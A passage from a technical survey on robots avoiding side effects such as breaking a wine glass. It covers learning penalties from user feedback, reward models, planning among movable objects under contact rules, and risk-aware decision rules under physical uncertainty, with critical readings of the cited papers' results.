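In some versions of approvals and corrections, the user also says whether the harm is mild or severe. Without that information, the robot labels every unacceptable action as severe. Ranking can also lead the robot to mislabel harmless actions, because the user must pick one of two actions even if both are safe, and the robot labels the other as severe.

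The robot picks the format f with the highest value of

ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the user will answer in that format, C(f) is the effort it takes, t is the current round, n_f is the number of earlier answers in that format, and ε is a small constant. The square root favours formats the robot has rarely used. V_f measures how far the user's labels differ from the robot's predictions after it has learned from them. The paper calls V_f the information gain and says the robot maximises it, but the formula divides by V_f, which doesn't match that description. Dividing could still be reasonable if a small remaining difference means the robot learned well from the format.

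After receiving the answers, the robot trains a classifier to label each action as harmless, mild or severe. It turns the labels into penalties, adds them to the task reward and plans again. It repeats these steps until it reaches its question limit or its predictions agree closely enough with the answers.

### An error in measuring agreement

To compare predictions with answers, the robot counts how often each label occurs among the actions available in a situation. Suppose the gripper is beside a glass and can move in four directions. The robot predicts that all four are safe, but the user says that one is severe. The predicted shares of harmless, mild and severe actions are (1, 0, 0), and the shares in the answers are (0.75, 0, 0.25). The robot measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

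D(p̂ ‖ q̂) = Σ p̂(l) log[p̂(l) / q̂(l)]

where p̂ holds the shares from the answers, q̂ the predicted shares, and l runs over the three labels. In this example, which follows one in the paper, the result is infinite because the predicted share of severe actions is zero. A working program would have to add a small constant.

Comparing only the shares has a more serious problem. Suppose the user says that moving left breaks the glass, and the robot predicts that moving right does. Both sets of shares are (0.75, 0, 0.25), so the divergence is zero. The robot would have no reason to ask more questions there, and might stop asking altogether, even though it had the dangerous direction wrong.

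### Results in simulation

Anand and colleagues tested the method with simulated users in the vase world and two others. In the navigation world, a robot damages grass by crossing it, and does severe damage where there are puddles. In the pushing world, the robot can avoid harm by wrapping a box before pushing it through a hazardous zone. The method's penalties were equal to or lower than those of other ways of choosing questions, but the robot took longer. The table gives the average cost of completing each task after 400 units of questioning.

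| World | Ignores side effects | Adaptive questions | Knows all penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 36.1 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| Vase | 36.0 | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| Pushing | 39.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

The paper concludes that task performance did not suffer substantially, but this is hard to accept for navigation, where the cost rose by 79%. A robot that knew every penalty still had a 42% higher cost than one that ignored side effects, so much of the increase came from avoiding harm. The rest came from imperfect learning.

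In an earlier experiment, the team also used the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, and included recordings of where players looked as a form of feedback. Avoiding collisions made the task faster, because each one sends the chicken back. The average cost fell from about 61,700 to 1,700.

### Thirty people and a real arm

The team then asked 30 people to teach a Kinova arm to carry a plush toy and a rigid box across a table of obstacles, some of them fragile. Hitting a fragile object counted as a mild side effect if the arm was carrying the toy and a severe one if it was carrying the box. Each participant taught the arm in four ways.

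| Method | Average penalty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive questions | 3.83 | 1.21 |
| Earlier method that adapts only the format | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 |
| Adaptive format, random situations | 11.55 | 1.57 |

Choosing the situations well clearly helped, and so did using more than one format. But the advantage over the earlier method is less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

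Participants found approvals significantly less demanding than demonstrations. They rated the arm as more competent after adaptive questioning than after demonstrations alone, but not significantly more competent than after the earlier method. Anand and colleagues report that people found the questions well matched to their priorities, but on a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were below the midpoint, at 3.14 for the choice of situations and 3.79 for the choice of formats.

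The task left out much of what makes protecting the wine glass difficult. The robot's state already recorded whether each obstacle was fragile, and it represented the arm only by the gripper's position on a grid. Users could therefore teach the robot to take fragility into account, but not how to recognise it or how to keep the rest of its arm from hitting things.

### Asking only what could change the plan

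A robot doesn't need to know whether it may move a vase in the next room if no sensible plan takes it there. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, use this to reduce the number of questions the robot asks its user. They divide the features of the world into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The robot treats the features it is unsure about as forbidden to change until the user gives permission.

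In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door and moving boxes that might contain fragile objects. The planner first finds the best route with all changes permitted, and this route dirties the carpet. It then forbids changes to the carpet and plans again, and the new plan involves a box and a door. It repeats this with different combinations of forbidden changes until the plans involve no new features. One box and one door never appear in any of these plans, so the robot need not ask about them. The planner also skips combinations that an earlier plan already answers, which in this example are 11 of the 16.

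If the robot may interrupt the user only once, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose it already has a permitted route to the mug, but could save 10 seconds by sliding the wine glass aside or 9 by pushing a cereal box. If it asks about the glass, then at worst the user forbids moving it but would have allowed pushing the box, and the robot takes 9 seconds longer than necessary. If it asks about the box, then at worst the user forbids pushing it but would have allowed moving the glass, and the robot takes 10 seconds longer than necessary. It therefore asks about the glass.

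The experiment ran 1,500 trials on a small grid with ten carpets in random places. The algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. A greedy method did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, and it fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, is about a robot that starts with no permitted plan. The robot asks about side effects, as few as possible, until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. According to their poster, this takes fewer questions than greedy methods and less computation than an exhaustive search.

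These methods suit yes-or-no permissions better than probabilities. If the owner forbids breaking the glass, the 2018 planner rejects every plan that has any chance of breaking it, including the detour.

### What an undisturbed room reveals

A robot may be able to learn some preferences without asking anyone. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Shah and colleagues (2019) that assumes people have already arranged a room to suit themselves, and infers their preferences from its state before the robot acts. If a wine glass is still intact on a shelf that people use every day, they have probably been careful not to knock it over.

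The inference is reliable only if the current state of the objects reflects what people want. A glass that someone left at the edge of the counter during a phone call isn't evidence of where they want it, and a vase that arrived this morning has no history of careful treatment to infer from. The comparison by Saisubramanian and colleagues also lists the method as unable to distinguish mild from severe side effects. The method could still supply a useful first guess, which the robot could then check by asking.

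### Reward models need examples of failure

A more scalable source of feedback is a *reward model*, a network trained to score videos of robots roughly as people would. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, argue that current reward models score bad behaviour too highly because their training data consist mostly of successes. In one of their videos, a robot has to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, yet all three models they tested gave high scores. The bowl is a bystander object, like the wine glass, and the models appear to have scored progress with the lid.

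Researchers compared the models with human judgments on 723 real-robot tasks, each with two to six recorded attempts. For each pair of attempts that people had scored differently, they checked whether the model preferred the one people had scored higher. Guessing would match people in 50% of pairs. The models matched them in 72 to 77% for picking up and placing objects, but in only 52 to 62% for using tools. The vision-language model behind ShieldVLA's safety margins had similar trouble recognising danger in single images.

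Tian and colleagues then gave examples of failure, without any retraining, to one of the models, which prompts GPT-5 to score video frames. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding images from real failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding scores for each moment of a failure improved it by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar ones. The study also did not test scored examples of good behaviour, which might have helped too.

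One objection is that more videos of failure won't help because the models cannot feel forces or hear glass crack. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged the same attempts accurately without that information. Another objection is that designers should write precise rules, which they can check, instead of training a model to imitate human judgment. Tian and colleagues agree that rules are easier to debug, but note that rules have been hard to extend to everything that can happen in an open environment. Another proposal is to make the models report their uncertainty, but it is difficult to estimate how often a model wrongly approves failures if the data contain almost no failures.

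The argument also affects what engineers should do with demonstrations in which something breaks. Balaji and colleagues improved their policies by filtering out these demonstrations, and gave operators live health bars to help prevent breakage. The discarded demonstrations would still be useful for training a reward model, which must be trained to recognize a broken glass.

### Missing and mistaken answers

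In adaptive feedback selection, the robot initially predicts that every action is safe, so it penalizes an effect only if someone has reported that effect or a similar one. Asking about vases might lead the robot to protect a wine glass if it represents both as fragile, but it won't lead the robot to protect a cookbook from spilled wine. Zhang, Durfee and Singh forbid changes not known to be acceptable, which is safer when harm is irreversible. Their rule covers only features in the robot's model, so it doesn't protect a cookbook that the model leaves out.

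Asking about the right action may not be enough when the action's outcome varies. A direct reach breaks the glass 10% of the time, so an owner who watches one reach and judges it by the result will usually approve. The owner would have to watch 29 reaches to have a 95% chance of seeing a breakage, and would lose about three glasses on average. The robot could show simulated reaches instead, but then the owner's answers would depend on the simulator's damage model.

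Anand and colleagues assume that answers are accurate, and acknowledge that biased ones can mislead the robot. If the robot relies on permission, a single wrong answer can be enough to let it cause damage. If an owner wrongly gives permission 10% of the time, and the robot asks about five objects that it should leave alone, there is a 41% chance that it will get permission to move at least one. Asking twice about each object and requiring permission both times would reduce this to about 5%, if the mistakes were independent. Asking twice would not help with a house guest who thinks the crystal is cheap glass, because they would give the same wrong answer both times.

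## Planning a path when each object has its own contact rules

Once an owner has said which objects the robot may move, the robot has to find a path to the mug that follows those rules. If a cereal box blocks the gap beside the wine glass, for example, the arm may push the box as long as the box stays upright, but it may not touch the glass. Roboticists call this kind of problem *manipulation among movable objects*, and each rule is an *interaction constraint*.

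The rules also cover indirect contact. *Planning with Selective Physics-based Simulation for Manipulation Among Movable Objects* (Saleem and Likhachev, 2020) defines an interaction as any collision that results from the robot's actions, including one between two objects. If the arm pushes the box into the glass, the robot breaks the glass's contact rule even though the gripper never came near the glass. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) applies the same standard to rules stated in words, such as an instruction to avoid a wine bottle.

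The search is hard because the planner must track the objects as well as the arm. An arm with seven joints takes seven numbers to describe, and each object adds six, three for position and three for orientation. With five objects on the shelf, a state consists of 37 numbers, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of objects.

### From picking up to pushing

Early planners simplified the problem by letting the robot move objects only by picking them up and putting them down. *A Planning Framework for Non-Prehensile Manipulation under Clutter and Uncertainty* (Dogar and Srinivasa, 2012) describes one by Stilman and colleagues (2007) that worked backwards from the goal and used the volume the arm would sweep through to find which objects had to move first. To fetch a milk jug, such a planner might have the robot empty the fridge onto the counter, take out the jug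 and refill the fridge. It could not plan to move a casserole that was too heavy to lift.

Dogar and Srinivasa kept the backward search and added pushing. Their planner first plans the final grasp as if the arm could pass through everything except the target. It then looks for a push or a grasp to move each object out of the space the arm would sweep through. That action also sweeps through space, so more objects may have to be moved. In one example, the robot pushed aside a box too large to grasp and then took a can, a plan that took 16.6 seconds to compute. The planner moves each object at most once, which keeps the search small but rules out some solutions. It also assumes that objects stay upright, so it can't predict that a push will topple a glass.

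### Yes-or-no rules

Saxena and colleagues let objects tilt and topple in the planner's model, and they write each rule as a function of the whole state x, meaning the arm and all the objects:

k_ij(x) = 1 if object i satisfies its rule j, and 0 otherwise

A state is valid if every rule of every object gives 1. The wine glass has one rule, which gives 1 as long as neither the arm nor another object hits it. The cereal box has several, which limit how far it may tilt and how fast it may move, and forbid it to topple or leave the shelf. The planner then looks for the cheapest path from the start to the goal:

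minimise Σ c(x_t, x_{t+1})

subject to: every x_t is valid, and x_{t+1} = T(x_t, a_t)

The cost c usually measures how far the arm moves. The transition model T is here a physics simulator that gives exactly one next state for each action.

Under this formulation, no time saving can justify breaking a rule, whereas a large enough saving could outweigh a penalty. But the planner doesn't penalize anything the rules permit, so if the box may tilt by up to 25 degrees, a path that tilts it by 24 scores no worse than one that leaves it upright.

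### Two checks for each motion

A planner may have to evaluate tens of thousands of motions. Simulating the physics of one takes about 1.5 seconds, so 10,000 would take more than four hours. A collision test, which only checks whether shapes overlap, takes about 30 milliseconds, or five minutes for the same 10,000. Saxena and colleagues therefore run the collision test first:

- If the arm touches nothing, the motion is valid.
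- If the arm touches an object that is off limits, the planner rejects the motion.
- If the arm touches only movable objects, the planner simulates the motion, because the box might slide harmlessly, topple or hit the glass.

Saleem and Likhachev had saved time in another way, by leaving most objects out of the plan. Their planner first plans a path as if the shelf were empty, then simulates that path with all the objects present. If the path breaks a rule, the planner traces the chain of contacts back from the object concerned, adds the first object it had ignored and plans again. This *selective simulation* is fast when only a few objects matter.

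SPAMP, Saxena and colleagues' planner, instead restricts where contact may happen. For most of the path, the arm turns one joint at a time by 4 or 7 degrees and touches nothing. Once the gripper is within 20 centimetres of its goal, the planner may try an *adaptive motion primitive*, a single motion that turns all the joints together to bring the gripper to the goal. Only this last motion may touch objects, and it may touch several. Nothing on the shelf moves before then, so the planner searches only over the seven joint angles. To find a promising last motion, it samples eight candidates, simulates them in parallel and steers the search towards three of them. It also postpones motions that closely resemble ones that have already failed.

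On the kitchen shelf, the arm would move without touching anything until it was close to the mug, then push the cereal box aside to reach it. If a row of boxes blocked the front of the shelf, more than 20 centimetres from the mug, SPAMP would find no plan even though the arm could push its way through. SPAMP also plans only as far as the grasp, so it doesn't check whether the arm will hit the glass when it pulls the mug out.

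Saxena and colleagues compared planners on a simulated table with six movable and six off-limits objects, and in a refrigerator with three movable and two off-limits objects. Each planner had up to half an hour per problem.

| Planner | Table: solved | Table: average time, easy and difficult problems | Refrigerator: solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAMP | 99% | 5 s, 11 s | 93% |
| Selective simulation, improved version | 91% | 8 s, 38 s | 91% |
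| KPIECE, the team's own version | 85% | 211 s, 210 s | 94% |

KPIECE explores by sampling motions at random. SPAMP had the highest success rate, according to the paper, but this version of KPIECE solved slightly more problems in the refrigerator. It took minutes instead of seconds to do so. The high success rates suggest that restricting contact to the last motion lowers the success rate only slightly in scenes like these, which have plenty of free space in front of the clutter.

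### Clearing the way with several pushes

When the front of the shelf is blocked, the robot has to decide which objects to move, where to and in what order. Saxena and Likhachev (2023), in *Planning for Complex Non-prehensile Manipulation Among Movable Objects by Interleaving Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, borrow a method for routing several robots to their destinations without collisions. Their planner, M4M, treats each movable object as if it could drive itself out of the way:

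1. It plans how to fetch the target as if the movable objects were absent, and records the volume that the arm and the target would sweep through.
2. It finds paths that take every movable object out of this volume, in steps of one centimetre, without collisions.
3. It picks one of these objects, works out a push that would move it along its path, and simulates the push. If the push breaks no rule, it becomes part of the plan.
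4. It checks whether the arm can now fetch the target without touching anything else. If not, it returns to step 2 with the objects in their new positions.

The pathfinding is quick because it ignores physics, and the slow simulator only has to test pushes that would help clear the way. In the mug example, the pathfinder would send the cereal box away from the glass. If the box turned and hit the glass in simulation, M4M would reject the push and try another.

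In simulated shelves with 5, 10 and 15 movable objects and four that were off limits, M4M solved 92%, 73% and 62% of problems within two minutes. A version that ran the pathfinder only once solved 79%, 54% and 36%, because pushed objects rarely end up exactly where the pathfinder planned. RRT, a random-sampling planner and the best rival, solved 55%, 40% and 26%. The abstract's claim that M4M solves at least twice as many problems as its rivals holds only with 15 objects.

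Many of these problems were easier than they looked. Among the five-object problems that M4M solved, the median time spent simulating pushes was zero, so the robot didn't need to push anything in at least half of them. In *Manipulation Among Movable Objects for Pick-and-Place Tasks in Cluttered 3D Workspaces*, Saxena (2023) sorted a new set of problems by how many objects were in the way and allowed five minutes for each problem.

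| Objects in the way | Problems | Solved by M4M | Solved by E-M4M |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98 | 78 | 97 |
| Two | 63 | 25 | 45 |
| More than two | 39 | 7 | 15 |

M4M commits to the first valid push it finds. If the robot has to move the flour before the cereal box, but M4M finds a push for the box first, it can't go back. E-M4M, its successor, can return to an earlier arrangement and try another order or destination. A further version, I-M4M, can also pick objects up and put them down elsewhere, which reduced the average number of moves in the hardest problems from 6.2 to 4.5.

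### Valid plans on a real robot

All four planners also ran on a PR2 robot, SPAMP at a table and the others at a refrigerator shelf. Every plan had already passed the simulator's checks.

| Planner | Plans executed | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| SPAMP | 39 | 32 |
| M4M | 16 | 12 |
| E-M4M | 20 | 15 |
| I-M4M | 10 | 7 |

The success rate stayed between 70% and 82% while the planners became much better at solving simulated problems. The later tasks were harder and there were few trials, so the success rates can't be used to rank the planners. But they suggest that better search can't prevent most failures on real hardware. Saxena attributes four of E-M4M's five failures to wrong friction values. In the fifth, an object caught on ridges in the refrigerator shelf that the simulated shelf didn't have. E-M4M "blindly relies" on its simulator, as the thesis puts it. I-M4M failed once because an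 object toppled, once because a pushed object hit the target, and once because the gripper missed its grasp.

### Scoring the disturbance instead

A robot that unloads a shipping container can't declare any of the goods off limits, because it has to pick up all of them sooner or later. It can only choose the order. If a can rests on a box, the robot should take the can first. Fromm and Birk (2016), in *Physics-Based Damage-Aware Manipulation Strategy Planning Using Scene Dynamics Anticipation*, choose the order by simulating each removal and scoring how much it disturbs the other objects:

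V = (volume of the hull around every place the object has been) / (volume of the hull around the object itself)

The hull is the smallest shape without dents that encloses something. An object that doesn't move has a V of 1. Before computing the hull, the planner doubles vertical movement, because a fall is more likely to break something than a slide. The penalty for a removal is the highest V among the objects the robot isn't handling.

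Suppose the wine glass is roughly a block 8 centimetres wide and 20 tall. If it slides 8 centimetres along the shelf, the hull doubles in width and V is 2. If it falls a metre straight down, V is (20 + 2 × 100)/20 = 11. A simpler measure, the distance between an object's first and last positions, would be zero for a can that rolled away and then rolled back to where it started.

V measures movement as a proxy for damage, so a gripper that crushes the glass without moving it still gets a perfect score of 1. *Self-Supervised Damage-Avoiding Manipulation Strategy Optimization via Mental Simulation* (Doernbach, 2017) is a follow-up by the first author of the 2016 paper, under a new surname. It defines damage avoidance as minimising unintended motion, on the grounds that detecting real damage is a research field of its own.

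The planner compares removal orders by building a tree, with one branch for each order, and adding up the costs along each branch. The tree has up to 206 nodes for five objects but more than six million for ten, so Fromm and Birk recommend dividing larger scenes into piles of four or five objects. The planner abandons an order as soon as its cost exceeds that of the best complete order found so far. This and other shortcuts removed about half of the nodes.

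In four simulated scenes, two in a container and two on a supermarket shelf, the best order averaged a score of 1.38 per removal, where lower is better, and the second best averaged 2.05. The chosen orders mostly matched what a person would do, with objects that support nothing coming out first. Doernbach acknowledges that human intuition is the only available standard for judging them. The 2017 work also trained a model on 40,000 simulated sequences, so that a robot could run its simulations while idle and then predict a good order in less than a second. The container simulation took 23 person-months to set up, including much of the research, and the supermarket simulation took three to four.

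### When every plan disturbs something

The most awkward of the four scenes was a supermarket shelf where goods had tipped onto one another, and even the best order had an average cost of 1.98 per removal. For the container, Fromm and Birk had treated anything above 2.0 as unacceptable. The same limit on the supermarket shelf would probably have ruled out the best order in many runs and left the robot with nothing to do. With a graded cost, the robot can still choose the least disruptive option.

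Yes-or-no rules can't rank violations. Tilting a milk carton by 26 degrees and smashing the wine glass both score 0, so if every path to the mug does one or the other, the planner reports that no path exists. A planner that uses graded penalties instead will choose the plan with the lowest penalty, however bad it is, so someone has to add a penalty threshold above which the robot stops.

The ranking can also be wrong. Suppose the shelf is so full that the arm must either slide the glass 4 centimetres or push a 30-centimetre-tall cereal box off the shelf, a drop of one metre. Sliding the glass gives a V of 1.5, and dropping the box gives (30 + 200)/30, or about 7.7. The planner would slide the glass, though many owners would rather have the cereal box fall than let a robot push a crystal glass. Weighting each object by its fragility would correct this, but somebody would have to choose the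 weights, as with any damage penalty.

For the wine glass, refusing to act is usually the better default, because the owner can get the mug some other way but can't undo a break. For the cereal box and the flour, a graded cost makes more sense. A planner could combine the two by considering only paths that obey a strict rule for the glass, then choosing the one that least disturbs everything else, rather than the one that moves the arm least. This would probably make planning slower. Fast search methods such as A* rely on an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high, and Fromm and Birk concluded that they couldn't construct one for their measure.

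### What the planner must know in advance

Checking a plan in simulation shows only that it follows the contact rules on the simulated shelf. If the simulator gives one outcome per action, the planner can miss a risk entirely. For example, if it simulates the direct reach for the mug once, the glass will most likely stay intact, and the planner will accept the reach no matter how strict the rule for the glass is.

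Uncertainty about mass and friction is a large part of the problem. Saxena tested I-M4M on 75 simulated problems that required pushing. It solved 69 when given the exact masses and friction values. When it planned with a single random guess for each value, between half and double the true value, it produced only 46 plans that obeyed the contact rules when run with the true values. Testing each push against 12 sets of guesses, a simple form of planning under uncertain physics, raised that number to 68.

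An object may break or spill even if the planner keeps it within the set limits. Saxena and Likhachev let every movable object tilt by up to 25 degrees and move at up to one metre per second. A straight-sided glass 7 centimetres across, filled to a centimetre below the rim, spills at about 16 degrees. An object reaches one metre per second after falling 5 centimetres, and an impact at that speed may be harmless to a soup can but not to crystal.

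*Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) set its contact limits using tests that damaged real objects. The robot had to retrieve an object from a cabinet so full that it could almost never avoid contact. To set the limits, the researchers steered the robot into a plastic cup and a cardboard tea box until both were substantially damaged, then used the measured forces to limit impulse, which is force accumulated over time. These limits are tied to harm more directly than a tilt angle is, but setting them requires destroying objects.

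SPAMP and M4M also need a list of which objects are movable. *MessyNav* (2026), a method for mobile robots in messy rooms, gets such a list from a vision-language model, which labels each object in an image as safe, fragile or immovable. The model then selects whether the robot should pick an object up, swipe it aside or avoid it. A strict rule is only as reliable as these labels, because a wine glass labelled safe loses all its protection. Labelling each object separately is also not always enough. *Leveraging Inter-object Affordances for Efficient Planning in Contact-rich Tasks* (2026) adds rules for pairs of objects, such as that a fragile object can't support a heavy one. This rule would stop a robot from moving the cereal box out of the way by setting it on top of the glasses.

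Objects that the robot can't see have no label. Saxena suggests treating the hidden parts of a shelf as full of off-limits objects, so that the robot pushes things only into places it can see, and replanning as more of the shelf comes into view.

Other recent planners also replan as they go. The one in *Push-Placement* (2026) computes a complete plan, carries out only its first action, and plans again from the resulting positions. This corrects small errors, but the method becomes unreliable when repeated pushes turn an object through a large angle. The planner in *Receding-Horizon Pushing with Composable Object-Centric Policies* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks several pushes ahead. When the arm can't carry one out, the planner penalizes that stretch of the path and looks for another. The team tested it on 22 objects in six simulated scenes and on a real Franka arm.

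## Choosing an action when the physics is uncertain

A planner that tests each push against several guesses at mass and friction, as Saxena's does, needs a rule for pushes that are harmless under some guesses and harmful under others. The right rule for the wine glass depends partly on where the uncertainty comes from.

### Chance and ignorance

Some of the uncertainty comes from chance. The arm's motors and cameras are never exact, so two reaches with the same plan can end differently, and the robot can't predict which outcome it will get by measuring beforehand. The rest comes from not knowing fixed facts, such as the glass's weight, the friction under its base, its exact position or how hard a knock it can survive. The robot can reduce this second kind of uncertainty by taking measurements.

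In the mug example, the direct reach breaks the glass 10% of the time. Suppose this is an average over two kinds of glass. With probability 0.8 the glass is stable, and the direct reach breaks it 1% of the time. With probability 0.2 it is top-heavy, perhaps because someone left wine in it, and the direct reach breaks it 46% of the time. The average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 46% = 10%. The detour breaks either kind 1% of the time.

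A 10% risk of breaking the glass on a single reach is the same whether it comes from chance or from not knowing if the glass is top-heavy or stable, but the two cases differ over ten reaches past the same glass. If every reach carried an independent 10% risk, the glass would break with probability 65%. If the risk depends on which kind of glass it is, the probability is 28%, because a stable glass will probably survive all ten. The robot can also update its estimate each time the glass survives. After one harmless direct reach, the probability that the glass is top-heavy falls from 20% to 12%, and the estimated risk of the next reach falls from 10% to 6.4%.

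### Four rules for the same glass

Let w be 1, so that one broken glass cancels out one delivered mug. An *expected-value* rule averages each option's score over both kinds of glass, and the direct reach scores slightly higher. A *worst-case* rule scores each option using the kind of glass that is worst for it, so the direct reach scores 0.95 − 0.46 = 0.49. A *chance constraint* rejects any option whose probability of harm exceeds a limit, here 5%.

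The fourth rule looks at the average of the worst outcomes, a quantity called *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR). *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines it by way of the value-at-risk, the cutoff beyond which a given share of the worst outcomes lies. For damage X, where high values are bad, and a tail of size α, it is

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(X) du

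where VaR_u(X) is the cutoff for the worst share u. Of 100 direct reaches, ten break the glass, so the worst five all do and the average is 1. Of 100 detours, one breaks the glass, so the worst five average 0.2.

| Rule | Direct reach | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.85 | 0.84 | Direct reach |
| Worst case | 0.49 | 0.84 | Detour |
| Breakage in at most 5% of attempts | 10% | 1% | Detour |
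| Average breakage in the worst 5% of outcomes | 1 | 0.2 | Detour |

Stopping never breaks anything, so a robot that minimised only the tail average would never reach for the mug. *RCSP* (2026), a planner for mobile robots, instead subtracts λ times the tail average from the average progress towards the goal. In the mug example, the detour scores highest on this objective for any λ between 0.125 and 4.25.

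For a single glass that is either whole or broken, the tail average adds little to the plain probability of breakage. Taken over the worst 5% of outcomes, it is 20 times that probability up to 5% and stays at 1 above that, so it is the same for a 10% risk as for a 50% risk. The tail average is more useful when the amount of damage varies. Suppose one plan breaks one glass in 5% of attempts and another breaks ten glasses in 0.5%. Both break 0.05 glasses per attempt on average, and a chance constraint would favour the second plan because it causes breakage less often. In the worst 1% of outcomes, however, the first plan breaks one glass and the second breaks an average of five.

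Every rule except the worst-case rule depends on the probability that the glass is top-heavy, which is often a guess. If it were 0.23 instead of 0.20, the expected-value rule would switch to the detour. The planner in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023) has no accurate probabilities for rare outcomes, so it ignores them when working towards the goal. It still considers them when checking for safety, where it only matters that they can happen.

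### Finding out which glass it is

If the robot could learn which kind of glass it faces before moving, it would reach directly past a stable glass, for a value of 0.94, and take the detour around a top-heavy one, for a value of 0.84. The average is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.92, compared with 0.85 for the best choice without that knowledge. The difference of 0.07 is the *value of information*. A test that identifies either kind correctly 90% of the time would still raise the value to about 0.905.

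Looking from another angle might reveal wine in the glass without risking damage, but a test push could break the glass. If w, the weight on breakage, is 1, the test push is worthwhile only if its chance of breaking the glass is below about 7%. If w is 10, the limit falls to about 0.8%, because breakage counts ten times as much while the information is worth roughly the same. If w is 100, the test has no value because the robot would leave the mug in place regardless of the result.

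Yuan and Holladay (2026), in *I Won't Know Until I Try*, built a planner that has a robot test objects by touch. The robot nudges an object to see whether it moves, scribbles with a pen to see whether it has ink, and pulls at a drawer or lifts a container to check whether it is empty. The planner records which properties the robot has tested and the results, so that it doesn't repeat a failed test. It first plans as if every test will turn out well, then replaces any steps that no longer work after each test. A test push can shift the object by an unpredictable distance, which the planner corrects for afterwards. But it assigns no probabilities to the results, so it can't weigh the chance that a nudge topples a glass against the benefit of knowing that the glass is stable.

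A planner can account for the benefit of looking first only if it lets later actions depend on what the robot observes. Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate this with two doors, one of them locked at random. Guessing a door takes 14 steps on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is open takes 2 steps and leads to the goal in 12. For a planner that looks for one fixed sequence of actions, checking the switch only adds two steps. Their planner searches for a main plan and an alternative, sorts simulated futures into two groups by what the robot would see, and assigns each group the plan that is faster for it. In a simulated version of the task, this planner succeeded in 71% of attempts, compared with 59% for one that ranked fixed sequences using the same kind of simulated futures.

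A robot can get the missing information through contact. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) compared planners for a seven-joint arm as its movements were made less accurate. At the highest level of error, planners that had to choose the whole motion in advance found no solution in 50 minutes. Planners that could choose the next motion after the arm sensed a contact still found one, though sometimes only a partial one. The arm could use this method to locate the back wall of the kitchen shelf, but not the glass, which contact might damage.

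### Rehearsing a plan with errors

A planner can estimate how risky a plan is by simulating it many times with small random errors. King (2016), in *Robust Rearrangement Planning Using Nonprehensile Interaction*, used this method to choose how HERB, a home robot, should push a box across a cluttered table. A random-sampling planner produced 50 plans, all of which worked if every object was exactly where the robot's model placed it. King then simulated each plan 400 times, shifting the objects by a couple of centimetres and a few degrees each time. Some plans succeeded in every simulation and others in fewer than a third.

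With 400 simulations, the estimate is usually within five percentage points of the true rate in the simulator, and halving that error takes four times as many simulations. King saved time by dropping the worst plan after each round and spending the remaining simulations on the others. In a test with a planetary rover, this method found the best plan with fewer than 4,000 simulations on average, compared with more than 16,000 when every plan received the same number.

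HERB then carried out seven of the selected plans ten times each. Plans with higher predicted success rates tended to do better, but one with a predicted rate of 41% failed all ten times. If that prediction were accurate, this would happen in only about one in 200 sets of ten runs. King traced the failure to errors in the physics model that the random shifts didn't cover, so rehearsal couldn't reveal their effects.

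These planners also counted only whether the goal was reached, so their definition of success was too narrow to protect a wine glass. King's last planner, which tracks how uncertainty grows over a sequence of pushes, did best in a crowded scene, partly because it let the positions of a bowl and a bottle become less certain as long as the box still reached its goal. With the mug as the goal, such a planner would let it become less certain that the wine glass was still standing, unless the designer made the glass part of the goal.

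Muhayyuddin, Moll and colleagues (2017), in *Randomized Physics-based Motion Planning for Grasping in Cluttered and Uncertain Environments*, included the surrounding objects in the test. In one of their scenes, a robot has to reach a wine glass through a crowd of cans. It may push the cans, but not too fast and not off the table, and it may not touch the glass until it is ready to grasp it. At each step the planner tries out several motions and repeats each one with random errors in the objects' positions, the friction and the motor commands. It then scores each motion as

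belief = (share of repeats that break no rule) × (share in which no object moves too far)

and usually continues from the motion with the highest score. The search therefore favours robust motions from the start, instead of comparing finished plans at the end.

Allowing for uncertainty made planning slower and less likely to succeed. With 20 objects, the planner found a plan in 100% of runs when it ignored uncertainty and 86% when it allowed for it. With 40 objects, the rates were 60% and 40%, and the average planning time rose from 72 to 182 seconds. (The caption of the results table appears to swap the two versions, but the planning times show which is which.) Some of the plans the cautious version rejected would have failed when executed, so its lower planning success rate doesn't mean that it performed worse in execution.

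The number of simulations limits which risks a planner can detect. The table shows how often none of a planner's simulations would include breakage, even with a perfect simulator.

| Planner | Simulations | Misses a 10% risk | Misses a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 8 per plan | 43% | 92% |
| Muhayyuddin and colleagues | 15 per motion | 21% | 86% |
| King | 400 per plan | almost never | 2% |

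Eight simulations were enough for Chowdhury and colleagues because a typical crossing of the hazards in their tests failed half the time. Using 16 or 32 brought no improvement. But eight simulations of the direct reach past the glass would often show no failures.

### Planning over beliefs

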